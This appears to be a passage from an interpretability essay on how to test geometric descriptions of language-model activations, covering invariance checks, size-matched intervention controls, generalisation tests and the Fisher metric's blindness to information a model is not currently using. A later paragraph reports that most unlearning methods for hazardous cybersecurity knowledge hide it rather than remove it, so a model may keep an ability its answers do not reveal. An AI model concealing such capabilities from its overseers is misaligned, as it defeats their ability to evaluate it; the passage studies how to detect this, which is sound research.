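Invariance is the easiest property to test. One applies a transformation that the architecture can undo, such as rotating the residual stream or rescaling one neuron, and checks whether the description still holds. If it doesn't, it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unless separate evidence shows that training favours those coordinates. Intrinsic dimension, for example, passes this test, but passing alone doesn't establish much about behavioural meaning.

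A stronger test is to predict, before intervening, how much the output will change. The prediction should beat a simple alternative. In Picozzi's feature-removal experiment, for example, a feature's activity alone predicted the size of the effect fairly well, so a geometric measure that did only slightly better would add little.

Interventions need a control of the same size, because any large change to an activation can damage a model's performance. If the intervention removes a subspace, the control should remove another subspace that contains about as much variance, not just one with the same number of dimensions. If it adds a steering vector, the control should add a random vector of the same length or, better, one with the same predicted KL divergence. Comparisons with random directions weakened the case for separate safety subspaces in the weights.

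The last test is whether the description works on inputs unlike those used to find it. If a weekday curve fitted to questions about adding days is the model's general representation of weekdays, it should also work on a diary entry or a delivery schedule. Tigges and colleagues give a good example of this test for neurons. They wrote short descriptions of what neurons do and used them to write new text, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron.

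Goodfire's opening post describes a curve of similar-sounding words in activation space but does not test whether the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders split the curve into many features with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" or "Por". The curve as a whole follows how the words end, which is a neater description. One could test whether the model uses the curve by moving an activation along it while the model writes a poem and checking whether the choice of rhyme changes as predicted.

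### Information that the model isn't using

The Fisher metric passes the invariance test and predicts small output changes by construction, but it can miss information in an activation that the model is not currently using. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are a × b, where a stores a fact and b is 1 when the prompt asks about that fact and 0 otherwise. When b is 0, changing a from 0 to 5 does not affect the output, so the metric gives the change zero length. When b is 1, the same change raises the probability of the answer from 50% to 99.3%.

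This also happens in ordinary text. A model reading a story may store a character's name long before writing it. The metric for the next token gives that information little or no length. Summing the metric over later tokens would include it if the name appears in them. *FishBack* notes that its metric can be zero along many directions, and its method takes the shortest step among those the metric can't distinguish.

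Unused information matters for safety because a model may keep a dangerous ability that its current answers don't reveal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for training models to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In separate tests, neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add to the output detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

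A probe or a cluster can help detect hidden knowledge even if it fails every test of its effect on the model's current output. It supports the claim that the information can be read from the activations. Finding out whether the model could use that information requires other prompts, further training or an intervention that turns the relevant mechanism back on.
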